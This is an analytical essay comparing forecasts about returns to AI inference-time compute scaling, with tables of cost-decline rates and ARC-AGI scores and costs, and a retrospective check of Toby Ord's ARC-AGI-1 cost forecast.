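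| Ord in the discussion thread, February 2026 | Boost from all compute scaling | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | Cheap reinforcement learning gains run out and inference costs recur |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Price of a fixed capability | No date given; price falls 5- to 10-fold a year | Smaller models and better methods keep cutting costs |
| Greenblatt of Redwood Research, February 2026 | Task length against budget | Each model levels off, newer ones at longer tasks | Human cost is the right yardstick |
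| Brown, June 2026 | Plateau in scaling curves | Very far out and may vanish | New models keep learning to use more compute |
| AI Futures Project | Growth in time horizons | No separate date for inference | Most recent gains did not come from inference scaling |

Three of these forecasts are Ord's, so the GovAI report is not independent support for his later date. The other forecasts don't directly contradict his, because Epoch AI could be right about falling prices and Brown about a distant plateau even if scaling contributes less to overall progress.

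### One test or harder tasks

Ord observed in October 2025 that, for many models and benchmarks, 100 times more inference raises the score from about 20% to about 80%, although some scores plateau sooner or rise more slowly. A forecaster who follows one such benchmark will see most of the gains within about a 100-fold increase in inference, even if the model could benefit from far more compute on harder tasks.

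ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at both high and maximum effort. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, maximum effort raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with identical scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. This suggests that the few remaining tasks are faulty or unusually hard, so a flat curve on ARC-AGI-1 gives little information about how much further the models could improve.

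According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the curves for reasoning models typically show "asymptotic behavior as thinking time increases", meaning that scores rise by less and less as they approach a limit. This supports Ord's description of individual curves, but it doesn't show how much of the flattening comes from the model and how much from the test.

Differences between models are easier to see on measures of task length. The AI Futures Project's forecasters point to METR's curves of time horizon against tokens, on which GPT-4o levels off at roughly 10 minutes while GPT-5 passes two hours. A buyer can use either model for a 10-minute task, but no practical budget makes GPT-4o a substitute for GPT-5 on a two-hour task. A fixed exchange rate between inference and better training, such as the one Ord uses, therefore works only for tasks that both models can do.

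This also affects how much of the progress forecasters attribute to inference. Those who compare models on short tasks will find that an older model can close much of the gap with a newer one by using more tokens, while those who compare them on long tasks will conclude that training made the difference.

### One model or a succession of models

Brown could be right even if every current model plateaus, because the next model may plateau later. Ord also allows for this, comparing scaling to Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where a steady rise may consist of many S-shaped curves, each from a new technique. His forecast covers only current techniques. He doubts that new ones will always arrive in time, but he doesn't rule it out.

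The refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one particular task, may be a new technique. It is a form of inference-time scaling because the extra work goes into a single task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as the defining theme of work on the ARC puzzles in 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles for $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. Whether the loop counts as a new technique or an extension of an old one is partly a matter of definition, which makes a forecast about "current" techniques hard to score.

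How fast the plateau moves matters as much as where it is now. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, in the year to mid-2026. If the number of tasks stayed constant and the plateau moved outward faster than that, the average budget would never catch up with it, and price and supply would limit the gains. If the plateau moved more slowly, budgets would eventually reach it, and more compute would then bring almost nothing.

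Ord does not expect companies to stop scaling inference in either case. He thinks they will divide compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in proportion to how much each improves capabilities per doubling. He gives 3:1:2 as a possible ratio, which would put a third of the compute into inference. He expects the pre-training share to decline as high-quality text runs out, so inference could keep growing even as its returns get worse.

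### Average users and the highest payers

The sceptics' cost argument is strongest for ordinary use. If people keep paying the same amount per query, a company can use ten times more compute on each one only after compute becomes ten times cheaper. Ord thinks what companies can serve and what people can afford will limit growth in inference, and that companies will then return to getting what they can out of pre-training. He expects the next few years to resemble a mix of 2025 and the years 2022 to 2024.

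Brown's examples, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, concern buyers with unusually valuable problems. Spending on the most expensive answers has already grown greatly. ARC Prize later estimated that o3's best result on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $4,500 per puzzle, 5.7 orders of magnitude more than a one-cent ChatGPT answer. Pre-training compute grew by about six orders of magnitude from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Comparing money with compute is rough, but these figures largely contradict the sceptics' forecast if it was about the largest budgets.

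It has held up better as a forecast about everyday use. Ord noted in the GovAI report that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most inference. That is one order of magnitude, compared with eight between a cheap query and Brown's $1 million answer. A subscription price does not show what people would pay for a single answer, but it suggests how far apart the markets for everyday use and very expensive answers are.

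The gap could narrow if better answers became worth proportionally more. In the discussion thread, a reader pointed to two OpenAI charts in which the company's compute and revenue both rose about threefold a year. On this view, exponentially rising costs are sustainable because the value of the output rises just as fast.

Ord accepted the figures but doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue. Under the scaling laws for pre-training, a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.05), so halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute. He found it implausible that such a weak relationship, combined with changing prices and competition, would make revenue almost exactly proportional to compute. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he did not believe that ten times more compute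 in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

This is central to the disagreement, because a company with rising revenue per task can keep increasing inference even when each gain costs more. Two charts covering a few years at one company cannot settle it. Text-prediction error is also a poor measure of commercial value, since a small improvement could make a model reliable enough for a new kind of work.

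Public tests give little evidence about the buyers who would pay most. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a limit o3 would have exceeded on its third puzzle at $4,500 per puzzle. The leaderboard's curves therefore stop far below the budgets Brown has in mind.

### Work with and without a reliable check

The forecasters also have different kinds of work in mind. According to the GovAI report, extra inference helps most in mathematics and programming, because answers can be checked objectively. The report also lists tasks that require methodical reasoning and tasks that take people a long time. A company could spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question, whereas making the model ten times larger raises the cost of every answer.

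Greenblatt doesn't expect returns to stay good even when answers can be checked perfectly. For Lean proofs and easily tested software, he thinks users can keep adding compute, but that costs may eventually grow exponentially compared with a person's. Performance on such tasks might never strictly plateau, but improving it further would become too expensive.

Ord thinks that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree inference scaling, improves only the abilities that training can verify and that companies care enough about to train heavily. If he is right, benchmarks overstate progress more than they did before reasoning models, because they tend to measure those same abilities. A slowdown could then begin in work that is hard to verify while benchmark scores are still rising.

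The results from 2026 partly fit this. Larger budgets helped GPT-6 Astra solve more Erdős problems, where a computer checked each proof. But the two Claude agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to write research papers found no good use for the budget they already had. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How one assumption moves the date

Ord's ARC-AGI-1 forecast shows how much a date can depend on one number. He started from the 1,000-fold gap between o3's $3,000 per puzzle and a person's $3. Epoch AI's estimates at the time implied that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a task about threefold a year, and that compute itself became about 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these give a fall of about fourfold a year. The time needed to close a gap is

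years = log(gap) / log(yearly fall in cost)

A fourfold yearly fall would close a 1,000-fold gap in 5.0 years. The next table changes only the rate of decline and counts from January 2025.

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Ord's assumption in 2025 | 5.0 | January 2030 |
| 5-fold | Lower end of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 4.3 | Spring 2029 |
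| 10-fold | Upper end of the same estimate | 3.0 | January 2028 |
| 13-fold | Roodman's average for five benchmarks | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |
| 390-fold | ARC Prize's figure for ARC-AGI-1 in 2025 | 1.2 | March 2026 |

Using the top of Epoch AI's range instead of Ord's rate brings the date forward by two years. The starting cost has a smaller effect. If o3 cost $30,000 per puzzle, as Ord later presumed, the gap would be 10,000-fold, which would add 1.7 years at his rate or one year if costs fell tenfold a year.

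Ord listed the main uncertainties. The threefold figure was imprecise, improvements in training might not match those in inference, and he could only guess that more than three orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress remained. He allowed for these by giving "less than 6 years" as his best guess.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-1

The wait was about a year. The table shows how the cost of reaching about o3's score changed.

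| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 88% | $4,500 (later estimate) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The November figures come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), in which the Deep Think cost is presumed. The software developer Simon Willison quotes ARC Prize's estimates for o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and ARC Prize described the change as a roughly 390-fold efficiency improvement in one year. The last row is ARC Prize's result as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. At $0.52, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a sixth of Ord's human price and scored 10 points higher than o3.

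Ord's best guess of less than six years was literally correct, but his central estimate of five years was more than four times too long. He had also described o3's result as a glimpse of what would be possible at ordinary cost in 2030, and warned that treating the jump from 32% to 88% as a few months of progress would lead people to overestimate future progress. On this benchmark, people who treated the jump that way were closer to the truth than he was.

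The result is consistent with logarithmic returns, which may even help explain it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored about 76% at its cheaper setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. If a successor scored 12 points higher at the cheaper setting, the price of reaching 88% would fall 172-fold, even if the price of compute stayed the same. The flatter a model's curve of score against compute, the more a modest improvement in the next model reduces the price of a given score.

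Flat curves can't be the whole explanation, because the cheaper o3 setting was overtaken just as quickly. According to the November post, reaching 75% cost $200 per puzzle with o3 and $0.49 with Gemini 3 Pro eleven months later. The cost fell about 400-fold even though 75% is well below the top of o3's curve. Better training, shorter reasoning and lower prices probably all contributed, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

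Some of the fall may also be specific to these puzzles. OpenAI tuned its o3 preview on the benchmark, and companies have advertised their ARC-AGI scores since, so they have a strong reason to train for similar problems. Roodman's average fall of 13-fold a year is much slower than the fall on ARC-AGI-1. At that rate, Ord would still have been too pessimistic, but by about two years instead of four.

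Matching an old score also doesn't mean matching a current frontier model. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above o3's result. It scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's table lists several models with this pattern, including Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

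Ord was right that o3's result was uneconomical when it appeared. The GovAI report predicted that inference scaling could create a period when AI systems match human performance but cost more than human labour. On ARC-AGI-1, that period lasted a little over a year. It would last longer on work where prices fall more slowly, giving policymakers more time to see the capability before it spread.

### Testing the 2027 forecast

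The date by which Ord forecast appreciable slowing has not yet arrived. There was no obvious slowdown in the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's hardest test. Claude Opus 5 set the record with 30.2% in July, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and GPT-6.2 100%. Part of that jump may come from the set-up, because ARC Prize accepts results from two different set-ups. One passes on notes that the model selects, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

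In February, a reader asked Ord whether a straight line of progress through the end of 2026 would be evidence that a new S-curve had begun. He gave several reasons why progress might continue without one: reinforcement learning still had room to grow, engineers could improve the methods, and companies were about to receive a lot of new compute. He also expected METR's time horizons to keep rising, partly because developers were spending more on inference, so a benchmark that ignored cost might not show the problem he was describing.

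This makes the forecast difficult to refute with headline scores alone. A fair test would compare successive models at the same cost per task, or at the same share of human cost. If Ord is right, the gains at a fixed cost should shrink in 2027, even if the best scores continue to rise. But prices are also falling, so the comparison would have to distinguish savings due to better models from savings due to cheaper chips. Otherwise, progress from other sources would be mistaken for gains from compute scaling.

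Testing Brown's view would require larger budgets and tasks hard enough that scores have room to rise. If Brown is right, models released in 2027 should still be improving at token counts where the 2026 models had levelled off. Brown wants evaluators to publish full scaling curves and companies to update their safety frameworks for realistic high-compute use. Those curves would provide the data for both tests only if evaluators also reported prices and ran the older models at the same large budgets.
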